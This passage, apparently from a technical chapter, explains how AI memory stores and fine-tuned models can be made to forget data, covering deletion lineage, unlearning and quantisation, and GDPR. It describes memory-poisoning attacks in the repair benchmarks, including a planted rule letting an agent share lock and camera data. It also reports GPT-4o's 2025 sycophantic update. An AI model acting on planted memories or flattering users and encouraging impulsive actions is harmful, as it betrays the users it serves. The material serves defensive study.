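An operator can make such searches easier by saving every version of the prompt and logging which version each request used. The shop could then also find every customer who received the 40-day promise. It would still have to write to them and decide whether to honour the promise.

### Copies that survive deletion

Undoing a stored memory is harder because systems write new memories from old ones. Suppose a customer asks the shop to forget that she is allergic to wool, and the shop deletes her message. But the memory service has already extracted a fact from it, summarised the conversation and used the summary to update her profile. Any of these derived records can still bring the allergy into a later context. The search index and last night's backup also hold traces of it.

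Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information survives deletion. They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write summaries and facts from them. Then they deleted the 71 messages in the ordinary way and searched everything left in storage. They recovered information about 70 of the secrets. The model had copied 60 secrets exactly into a derived memory. In some other cases, only the subject remained, for example that the user had mentioned a door code.

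An earlier run with a smaller model and 35 secrets shows where the information was.

| Where the researchers looked after ordinary deletion | Secrets found, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Unused space in the database file, where deleted rows remained | 35 |
| Vectors that the index had only marked as deleted | 26 |
| Readable summaries and facts, exact secret | 14 |
| Readable summaries and facts, at least the subject | 22 |

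Reading the unused space requires access to the files, so an ordinary customer couldn't do it. The summaries and facts are a more immediate problem because the assistant's own search can return them. Ameur and colleagues also found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 keeps a history table, and that deleting a memory writes its old text to that table.

Encrypting each message with its own key and then destroying the key makes the copies in unused space and old backups unreadable. In the larger experiment, however, this reduced the number of leaked secrets only from 70 to 67, because the derived records had their own keys.

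The same problem arises with bad instructions. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that write reusable skills from their past work. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing every later skill that descended from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Deletion can work well when the operator knows which entry is responsible. In one experiment on memory poisoning, Gao and colleagues deleted the planted entry, repeated the search and asked the model again, and more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. They knew which entries they had planted, though, whereas an operator has to find them first. An agent that retrieved the entry before it was deleted may still have it in its context or in a plan it is carrying out, so the operator also has to restart that agent's session.

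### How far should a deletion reach?

To erase derived records, a system has to know which records came from which sources. Ameur and colleagues build this into the encryption of their own system, LinEra. The key of a derived record $d$ depends on the keys of all its parents, the texts from which the model wrote it. In simplified form,

$$k_d = H(k_{p_1}, k_{p_2}, \ldots, k_{p_m}, r_d)$$

where $H$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse and $r_d$ is a secret value for that record. If the system destroys the key of one message, it can no longer compute the key of the summary, or of the profile written from the summary. It doesn't have to find these records, and old copies in backups become unreadable too. In the test with 71 secrets, the researchers recovered none of them.

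The system still has to decide what counts as a parent of a record. Ameur and colleagues count everything that was in the model's context when it wrote the record, including earlier memories, because any of it could have influenced the text. They also tried counting only the three texts most similar to the new record. This erased far less, but the subjects of 13 of the 71 secrets leaked.

The broad rule can erase a great deal. If users delete a random share $p$ of their messages, a record with $f$ source messages survives only if all $f$ of them do, which has a probability of

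$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of messages are deleted, a record with 4 sources has a 96% chance of surviving, and a record with 200 sources has a 13% chance.

The experiment's results fit this formula closely. When the model summarised whole sessions and also received related memories from earlier ones, each derived memory had an average of 182 source messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time, without earlier memories, each derived memory had an average of 3.8 source messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of the derived memories.

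This comparison changes both the amount of conversation and the use of earlier memories, and both seem to matter. Ameur and colleagues calculated from the smaller model's log that whole-session summaries would lose 18.9% of derived memories without earlier memories, compared with 74.8% when earlier memories were included. A summary written from older summaries inherits all their sources, so the number of sources grows with every generation.

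The losses also affect answers. On questions whose evidence survived, a score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows. Writing new summaries from the remaining messages brought the score with session summaries back to 27.9, but required another model call for each affected session. So if the shop expects deletion requests, it should write small memories from short stretches of conversation and keep the original messages that customers haven't asked it to delete, so that it can rebuild memories from them.

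LinEra can't erase what the customer repeated in another message, what someone copied out of the system beforehand, or what the shop has trained into the model's parameters. The files still show which records existed and how they were connected, but not what they contained.

### Removing bad memories and keeping good ones

Erasing too much may be acceptable when a customer asks for privacy, but when an attacker has planted a false refund rule, the shop also wants to keep its thousands of legitimate memories.

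In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do both. They wrote 310 cases in which malicious content reaches an agent during ordinary work. In one, an attacker plants a standing rule for a smart home, letting the agent share information about locks and cameras without asking again. The researchers ran every case on all 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. If the content was in memory afterwards, they made two copies of that memory. They used one to test whether the agent would act on the planted content, and asked the agent to repair the other. The repair request was the same in every case and didn't identify the bad content.

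The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, averaged over the configurations. But they kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Checking only whether the bad content was gone would have overstated the success rate by about 30 percentage points. The standard is strict because losing a single required memory counts as failure.

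Results depended heavily on the combination of software. The table shows the share of poisoned cases that GPT-5.5 repaired while keeping all good memories intact. OpenClaw and Hermes are the agent programs, and "native" means the memory files that each program uses by default.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
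| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM was the best of the four with one program and the worst with the other, although both used the same model. An operator therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose a memory system that can be repaired. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the results, agreeing with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample. Small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 93% and 24% is far too large to come from judging errors.

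MemSecBench counts a repair as either complete or failed. Another test, PurgeBench, gives partial credit. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes its score, Recovery-Completeness:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{ER} \cdot \text{UR}}{\text{ER} + \text{UR}} \times \text{RR}$$

ER (eradication) measures how much of the poison the repair removed, UR (utility retention) measures how much useful memory it kept, and RR (re-emergence resistance) measures how well it kept the poison from returning. The fraction is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. Suppose a repair scores 0.9 for eradication, 0.6 for utility and 0.8 for resistance. The harmonic mean is $1.08/1.5 = 0.72$, and the final score is $0.72 \times 0.8 = 0.576$.

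Doing nothing scores zero because ER is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because UR is zero. In the example, keeping more useful memories would raise the score more than removing the rest of the poison. If the repair removed all the poison instead of 90%, its score would rise only to 0.60. If it kept 90% of the useful memories instead of 60%, the score would rise to 0.72.

Munirathinam poisoned a memory store with 30 entries of five kinds and compared seven repair procedures. The best one deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the false memories looked plausible. No automatic procedure could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source, since deleting the entry also deletes the true part. The memorywire software sets such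 entries aside for a person to review.

These results favour recording the source of every memory, which is a feature of memorywire, but Munirathinam developed both memorywire and the benchmark. With only 30 poisoned entries, the exact scores are weak evidence. The ranking still has a plausible explanation, because a false return period looks like any other, but an operator may know that it came from a stranger's web page. Recording sources helps less against attacks such as the pre-filled "Summarize with AI" prompts, which arrive as if the user had written them.

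### Snapshots and selective repair

A snapshot is a copy of the whole memory store at one moment. If someone planted the false refund rule on Monday and the shop notices on Friday, it can restore Sunday's snapshot. It doesn't need to know which records came from the false rule, because all of them are newer than the snapshot. But it also loses every good memory saved from Monday to Friday.

Restoring old data can also undo a deletion. If the customer with the wool allergy asked the shop on Wednesday to forget it, Sunday's snapshot still contains the entry. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback from the current time $t$ to an earlier time $t_0$ as

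$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

$L$ is the set of memories the assistant can use, and $P_t$ applies the deletions and access rights in force today. The shop has to keep a list of deletion requests outside the snapshots and apply it after every restore. The list should identify records without repeating their text, or it becomes another copy of what was deleted.

The goal of selective repair is to remove the false rule and its effects while keeping everything else from that week. This requires a derivation graph, a record of which memories and actions came from which earlier ones. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph in software that sits between an agent and its memory. In the paper's example, a support agent looks up order 841 and stores the belief that the order qualifies for a refund, but the lookup turns out to be wrong. MemTX starts at the false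 belief and follows the graph to everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. It then handles each record according to its type.

| What came from the false belief | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it permanently |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the system can rebuild it from sources that are still valid |
| An action that the agent can reverse | Logs that someone has to compensate for it |
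| An action that the agent can't reverse | Logs it as a harmful effect that has already left the system |

If the agent has already paid the refund, MemTX can only flag the payment. It tries to prevent such cases by blocking irreversible actions while any new belief is still waiting for its checks. It doesn't carry out the compensation for reversible actions either.

Li and colleagues tested the protocol's rules in 5.5 million possible states of a small system and found no violation in the final version. Earlier checks had exposed a bug in which a cancelled change left some derived records active. The final result is good evidence that MemTX marks every recorded descendant. But if an agent repeats the false belief from a memory in a new entry without noting the source, MemTX can't find that entry, and it remains.

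Using the graph can also remove too much. MemTX revokes every belief that descends from the false one, even those that another source independently supports. Lin and colleagues describe a method that keeps independently supported records and recomputes only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some of the errors came back.

In tests with five models, MemTX did better than eight alternatives on four and roughly matched the best alternative on the fifth. Li and colleagues wrote the 90 test cases around the kinds of failure MemTX is meant to prevent, and five of the alternatives were their own versions of other people's systems. The comparison therefore shows that the design does what they intended, but not how often it would help in a real shop.

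Few systems offer anything comparable. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of them, or 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieval and 66 with forgetting. The rollback mechanisms restore stored information, undo a half-finished task or reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is the rarest. Their collection isn't complete, and such a survey wouldn't count the backups that many commercial databases have. But a backup restores only the stored entries, and an operator still has to work out what the agent did because of the bad ones.

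### Reading the source again

An operator can avoid some of this work by storing fewer derived memories. If the shop keeps its refund article and lets the model read it whenever a customer asks, correcting the article is enough, because there is no old summary to contradict it.

In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared rereading the current documents with repairing the agent's memory, using medication lists from intensive-care records. After an agent had used the records, Chu either revoked a document that belonged to another patient or replaced a document with a corrected version. The agent then answered from the current documents or from a memory that the software had repaired. Every method removed the revoked document or everything derived from it before the next question, which makes it less impressive that the agent never listed the revoked drug in 288 tests after a revocation.

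Replacements were harder. After rereading, both models adopted the corrected dose for all 13 patients, but with repaired or rebuilt memories they did so for only 8 or 9. In every failed case, the memory text contained the corrected dose, but the model left it out of its answer. Differences in overall success, which also required keeping all the other medications, were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that rereading is more reliable.

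The difference in token use was clearer. Repairing only the affected memories used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of them. But on short records, writing, repairing and using a memory together still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory took fewer tokens in total than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the model had cut its extracted notes short. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task used the fewest tokens at every length.

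Chu tested two 7-billion-parameter models in a setup where the relevant documents were already identified. A shop can identify the relevant document for a refund policy, which has one official source. This is harder for a customer's preferences, which may be scattered over two years of conversations. The shop then needs memories derived from those conversations. Before anything goes wrong, it needs to save each memory's source, its date and a list of the records written from it.

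## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Suppose the shop fine-tuned its assistant on a year of support conversations, including the one in which a customer mentioned her wool allergy. She now asks the shop to erase this information. The shop can delete the conversation and every memory derived from it, but her message also changed the model's parameters during training, and every later training step started from those changed values. The shop has four options.

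| Option | What it guarantees | What it costs | What good learning it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | The exact model from before the training | Storage for old copies, and time to switch over | Everything the model has learned since |
| Detach an unmerged adapter | The exact model without the adapter | Almost nothing | Everything in that adapter |
| Retrain without the data | A model that the data never influenced | A full training run, or part of one if the shop trained in shards | Only what the deleted data taught, though shards can weaken the model |
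| Unlearn approximately | Nothing formal | A short training run and a lot of testing | Hard to predict |

### Going back to an older copy

Restoring a checkpoint replaces $\theta$ with a copy the shop saved earlier, which must predate the training on the customer's message. If the shop trained on the message in March and she complains in June, it needs the February checkpoint and loses three months of other training.

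In April 2025, OpenAI had to restore an older version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after an update made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

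Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The first users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

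The older copy also lacked any improvements the update had made. Restoring parameters doesn't change an external store, so users kept their chats and any memories saved during those days. Those memories could matter, because OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's memories made the sycophancy worse.

### Detaching an adapter

If the shop trained an adapter and kept it separate, it can stop loading the file. The model then computes with $W$ again instead of $W + BA$, and the customer's message no longer influences its answers. The shop also loses everything else the adapter learned from that year of conversations.

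The shop would lose less if it trained a separate adapter for each month and removed only March's. But if it trained the April adapter while the March one was active, April's weights depend on March's. Removing the March adapter would then leave April's fitted to a model the shop no longer uses, and some influence of the March conversations could remain. To avoid this, the shop has to train each adapter on top of the original model alone, then test whether all twelve give sensible answers when loaded together.

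Merging makes removal harder but not always impossible. If the shop still has $B$ and $A$, it can subtract $BA$ from the merged matrix and recover $W$ apart from small rounding errors. This stops working once someone trains the merged model further, because the later changes depend on the adapter too.

### Retraining without the data

The standard for all unlearning is a model that never saw the data. Let $D$ be the full training set, $D_f$ the part to forget and $A$ the training procedure, which involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples. Unlearning is exact if its result has the same probability distribution as

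$$A(D \setminus D_f)$$

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets this standard by definition. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, call it the gold standard but say it takes too much computation to be practical for modern language models.

That is true of pretraining, but the shop's fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat. The shop can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning, remove one conversation from the training set and run the job again, perhaps in a few hours. The new model keeps almost everything learned from the other conversations, provided the shop still has them and is still allowed to use them.

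When full retraining costs too much, a developer can prepare for deletions by training in shards, a method Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer splits the training data into $S$ shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by a vote. When a record is deleted, only the model trained on its shard needs retraining. The developer can also add each shard's data in slices and save a checkpoint after each slice, so that retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the deleted record was added.

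With 20 shards, one deletion costs a twentieth of a full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If the developer collects $k$ requests for randomly placed records and handles them together, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

For 20 requests, that is 12.8 of the 20 shards, and for 100 requests it is 19.9. Even if nobody asks for a deletion, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the shop would have to run all 20 models for every question. Voting works well for a choice between "approve" and "refuse", but less well for replies to customers, because two good replies are rarely identical.

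### Training in reverse

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and trains it a little further, with the aim of making it behave as if it had never seen the data. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, and gradient ascent raises it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L(D_f)$$

Suppose the model gives "wool" a probability of 0.9 after the customer's name and the words "is allergic to". The loss for that word is 0.1. Gradient ascent might push the probability down to 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. But the loss has no maximum, so further updates keep lowering the probability and soon damage unrelated answers.

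Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It treats the text to forget as a bad answer and compares its probability with the one from the original model, $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Each NPO update is $2\sigma(\beta r)$ times as strong as a gradient ascent update. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the updates weaken. At the start, $r$ is 0 and the two methods' updates are equally strong. With $\beta = 1$, once the text has become 100 times less likely, an NPO update is only about 2% as strong. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for the length of the text.

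Most methods also train on a retain set, examples of what the model should keep. They minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retained examples count. The retain loss can cover only what the developer thought to include.

These objectives make one answer less likely but don't train the model to give a particular replacement. If the shop used them on its old refund rule, the model might output "60 days" instead of "30 days". Ordinary fine-tuning on the new rule, "14 days", makes more sense here. Unlearning is meant for cases like the allergy, where the shop wants the model to have no answer.

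Developers usually run an unlearning method for a fixed time, save several checkpoints and pick the best one afterwards. Di Gennaro and colleagues built a method, MASC, that decides by itself when to stop. At each position in the text, it compares the original next word with the model's top alternatives, and it stops once the original no longer dominates at enough positions. If the original token's share among these candidates is at most $\rho$ at a fraction $1-\alpha$ of $T$ positions, the probability of reproducing the whole text is at most

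$$\rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}$$

For 50 tokens, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is $0.5^{45}$, or about 3 in 100 trillion. But this limits only word-for-word repetition in response to that prompt. The model could still reveal in different words that the customer can't wear wool.

On three standard tests, MASC balanced forgetting and retention competitively while using a fraction of the usual computation. Di Gennaro and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models memorised more before unlearning, but afterwards they showed about the same traces of the forgotten text as smaller ones and had kept more of their other abilities.

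### Is a lower score always better?

A common test, TOFU, uses invented authors so that no model has learned about them beforehand. Researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about these authors, then try to make it forget 400 of the pairs. They measure the model's accuracy on this forget set and on the other 3,600 pairs, and often how well a membership inference attack can still recognise the forgotten records.

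An unlearned model should be compared with a retain-only model, which has trained on the 3,600 retained records and never on the 400 to be forgotten. A retain-only model still guesses some answers correctly, so driving forget accuracy to zero can overshoot. Unlearning can also overshoot on membership inference. Khan and Sohel (2026) state in *DurableUn* that an AUC near 0.5 means successful forgetting. Four established methods that reduced forget accuracy below 5% had an AUC of 0.000. An attacker who reversed the attack's guesses would identify every forgotten record, because unlearning had made those records conspicuously unfamiliar to the model.

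*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods on models that take images as well as text. The table shows some of their combined scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Forgetting | Other abilities | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, nothing removed | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
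| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor, which edits selected neurons | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |

Gradient ascent had the best robustness score because it left a model that could hardly answer anything, which made it hard to trick into revealing information. The first two rows are more troubling, because the model that still had all the information scored 0.687 for forgetting and the model that never had it scored 0.696. A combined score that barely separates these two is little help in judging whether unlearning worked. Three of the ten methods even scored higher overall than the retain-only model, the standard they are supposed to match.

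Chen and colleagues also tested how well each individual measure distinguished models that had seen the target data from models that hadn't. Accuracy on classification questions had an AUC of only 0.604. BLEU, which counts overlapping phrases, reached 0.910. A statistical test that compares the model's answer probabilities with those of the retain-only reference did best, at 0.991.

Relearning tests also need a reference model. In these tests, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on the forgotten data to see whether the knowledge comes back. Any model would learn something from that training, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Chen and colleagues therefore give the retain-only model the same amount of training on the same data. Suppose both models start at 10% accuracy, and after 20 steps the unlearned model reaches 70% and the reference reaches 30%.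 The difference suggests that the unlearned model still held much of the information, and that its initial 10% score was misleading.

The shop will rarely have such a reference, because building one means retraining without the data. If it could do that, it could use the retrained model and skip the unlearning. Researchers therefore compare methods on small models, where building a reference is practical, and a developer has to hope that the best method works equally well on a larger one.

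### Why forgotten content returns after compression

Developers often quantise a model before they release it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, so every parameter moves to the nearest one. With evenly spaced levels a distance $\Delta$ apart, the rule is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

This step can erase the effect of unlearning. Suppose the spacing is $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ and unlearning changes a parameter from 0.003000 to 0.003001. Divided by the spacing, both values are about 3.57, so both round to 4, and the quantised parameter is 0.00336 with or without unlearning.

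These are realistic sizes. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, studied Llama-3.1-8B with NF4, a common 4-bit format whose levels are unevenly spaced. Its narrowest bins were about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ wide, while typical changes from unlearning were around $10^{-6}$. They argue that the changes must be this small if the method updates every parameter and also protects the model's other knowledge. If the retain loss may rise by at most $\epsilon$, and $F$ measures how sensitive that loss is to a typical parameter, then each of $n$ parameters can move by only about

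$$\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{nF}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $F = 1$ and 8 billion parameters, the limit is $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Each changed parameter could move by a whole bin only if the method changed fewer than about 57,000 of them.

Sadhu and colleagues quantised models that had unlearned answers to questions about hazardous biology. Accuracy on those questions rose again by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points for unlearning methods based on gradient ascent. Quantisation did not reverse the effect of other methods, but mostly because they had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. An earlier ICLR 2025 paper had reported recovery of up to 83%.

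Rounding doesn't cancel the whole update, though. If parameters lie at random positions within their bins, changing each by $10^{-6}$ pushes about one in 840 across a boundary, and rounding then moves that parameter by a full bin. In a model with 8 billion parameters, more than 9 million would move this way. This may be one reason much of the forgetting survived in these tests.

### A three-way trade-off, with exceptions

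Khan and Sohel trained adapters on a 4-bit version of Llama-3-8B to forget the 400 TOFU questions, then simulated 4-bit rounding of the weights. The table includes the methods that had reduced forget accuracy below 5%.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Forget accuracy after 4-bit rounding | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
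| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GradDiff forgot the most before rounding, but its forget accuracy rose about 19-fold afterwards. Khan and Sohel conclude that no method can combine strong forgetting, good retention and resistance to quantisation. Their own method, DurableUn-SAF, also trains the model to fail on the forget set after simulated rounding. It passed their durability test in all three runs, but its retain accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the model had lost nearly everything it learned about the authors, not just the 40 it was meant to forget. Reducing the weight of the rounding term didn't restore retention gradually. Retain accuracy was 31.7% at one setting, where the model had not yet forgotten enough, and 4.5% at the next.

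Their results don't show that meeting all three goals is impossible, because SalUn, with its originally published settings, met them in one of three runs. Its retain accuracy averaged 58%, and it passed the durability test only in that one run. Such unreliability is a serious fault in a privacy measure.

Another reason for caution is that the simulated 8-bit rounding probably damaged the model. After rounding, every method had a forget accuracy of exactly 0%, even NPO, which had forgotten almost nothing and had answered 63.6% of the questions before rounding. Khan and Sohel call 8-bit quantisation harmless, but a harmless change would have left NPO near 63.6%. The simulation used a single scale for all weights at 8 bits and a separate scale for each row at 4 bits, which might explain the difference in results.

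They also found that the forgotten content didn't return when they merged the adapter into the model and quantised the result to NF4. Sadhu and colleagues did see it return in NF4 after training the model's own parameters. So 4-bit quantisation doesn't always bring forgotten content back, and a developer has to test the exact version that customers will use.

### Methods built to survive quantisation

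If small, scattered changes get lost in rounding, one remedy is to make larger changes in fewer places. Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, does this by first estimating which feed-forward layers contribute most to the unwanted answers. It then trains only those layers, skipping the parameters that matter most for retained knowledge. Finally, it enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest bin to that bin's width.

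MANSU's forget accuracy fell by a further 4 points after quantisation, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 3 points of the original model's. The method changes about 3.2% of the parameters, some 4,500 times as many as the formula allows for changes of that size, yet the model kept working, so the formula is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. The claimed guarantee that changes survive quantisation is also doubtful, because NF4's bins differ in width and a change as large as the narrowest bin can still round back to the old value in a wider one.

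Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose whole layers instead. Their method, FOM-UL, divides the size of each layer's gradient on the forget set by its size on the retain set, and trains the layers with the highest ratios. If the model still remembers too much, the method adds another layer. On Llama-3.2-1B, before any quantisation, the combination with gradient ascent had these scores out of 100:

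| Method | Remaining memorisation | Privacy leakage | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58 | 88 | 29 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 42 | 49 | 21 |
| SURE, an earlier method designed for quantisation | 21 | 42 | 20 |
| FOM-UL | 30 | 29 | 24 |

FOM-UL preserved more of the model's ability than SURE and leaked less, but it left more of the text memorised. Ranjan and colleagues report that FOM-UL suppressed memorised text better than competing methods after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. They don't claim a formal guarantee of erasure.

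### Blocking an answer without erasing it

An output filter checks each answer and withholds it if it contains, for instance, the customer's name together with her allergy. The shop can install one in an afternoon, and the model keeps everything useful it has learned. But the filter leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without the filter. The shop must also specify what to block, which may mean keeping a record of the fact the customer wanted erased.

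Some methods that researchers call unlearning make a model refuse by redirecting its internal vectors near the end of the computation, but leave intact the parts that produce the original answer. Sadhu and colleagues propose detecting this by measuring how much each connection contributes to the answer before and after unlearning. A score near 0 means that the contributions hardly changed and the knowledge is probably still there. The unlearning method MANSU scored 1.143, but changing a random set of components of the same size scored 0.743, so a high score may just mean that the method damaged the model broadly.

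### Does the right to erasure reach the parameters?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the deletion of their personal data under certain conditions. A saved memory that names a customer and her allergy is personal data, so the right covers the shop's external store. It covers the model's parameters only if they also contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do.

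*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that language models don't contain personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the paper argues that its parameters hold only statistical relationships between fragments, which don't relate to any particular person. On this view, someone about whom a chatbot makes a false statement can demand a correction of the output, or of a database behind it, but has no claim against the model itself. It also follows that illegal training doesn't make it illegal for another company to use the model. Denmark's data protection authority had already compared a model to a statistical report in 2023.

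The argument about fragments isn't convincing. A database also breaks a name into bytes that identify nobody, so the test should be whether the system can put them back together. The commissioner replies that encryption has a key that restores the complete original, while nothing restores a model's complete training data. But the customer is harmed even if someone can recover only one sentence.

The HmbBfDI's second argument is stronger. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Extraction usually requires a deliberate attack, expert knowledge and access to the training data to check the results. Researchers paid only $200 for one such attack, but the HmbBfDI points out that this covered 25 million queries and not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The argument is about particular models and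 attacks, so new extraction results can overturn it.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, said that authorities must judge separately whether each model is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, recognises that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that questions to the model would bring the data out, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model that only the shop's employees can reach may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

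If a developer illegally trained a model on personal data, an authority can impose a fine, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to delete the affected part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A company that uses someone else's model should check where it came from. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the illegal training doesn't affect its later use.

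The EDPB mentions unlearning and output filters among the extra safeguards a developer can offer. People could report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can try to remove the data. If an authority checks the result on the full-precision model but customers use a version quantised to 4 bits, it may approve a model that still reveals the data.

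Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, a risk that Hamburg had played down. It opened a public consultation on the subject in July 2025.

The law may soon change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position on simplifying the digital rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that they also want a new article explicitly letting developers process personal data for AI without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this ground, but its use for training has been legally contested.

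None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. Even if the law allowed training on personal data, it would still be an open question whether the finished model contains any. For now, the shop has to assume that the customer's request may cover its fine-tuned model, unless it can show that nobody is likely to learn about her allergy from it.

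## What happens when information moves from one path to another?

A customer asks the shop to take back a lamp five weeks after she bought it, which is past the 14 days. She explains that she was in hospital, and an employee tells the assistant to approve the refund as an exception. At this point the exception exists only in that conversation.

The memory service then saves an entry: "Customer got a late refund because she was in hospital." Months later, the shop collects the entries from well-rated conversations and fine-tunes its model on them. Although nobody attacked the system and each step looked useful, the model might now reveal that this customer was in hospital, or approve late refunds for people who have no such reason.

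In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general pattern. Legitimate information can become unsafe when a system reuses it for longer, for more people or with more authority than it had at first. They distinguish between permission to store a record and the record's authority to influence a decision. The shop may need the hospital entry to explain the refund to its accountant, but neither that need nor the good rating makes the entry a rule for other customers. The rating shows only that this customer liked the answer.

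| Where the entry is | Whom it can reach | What removes it | What can remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer, the shop and the company that runs the model | Deleting the chat, after any retention period | The saved memory |
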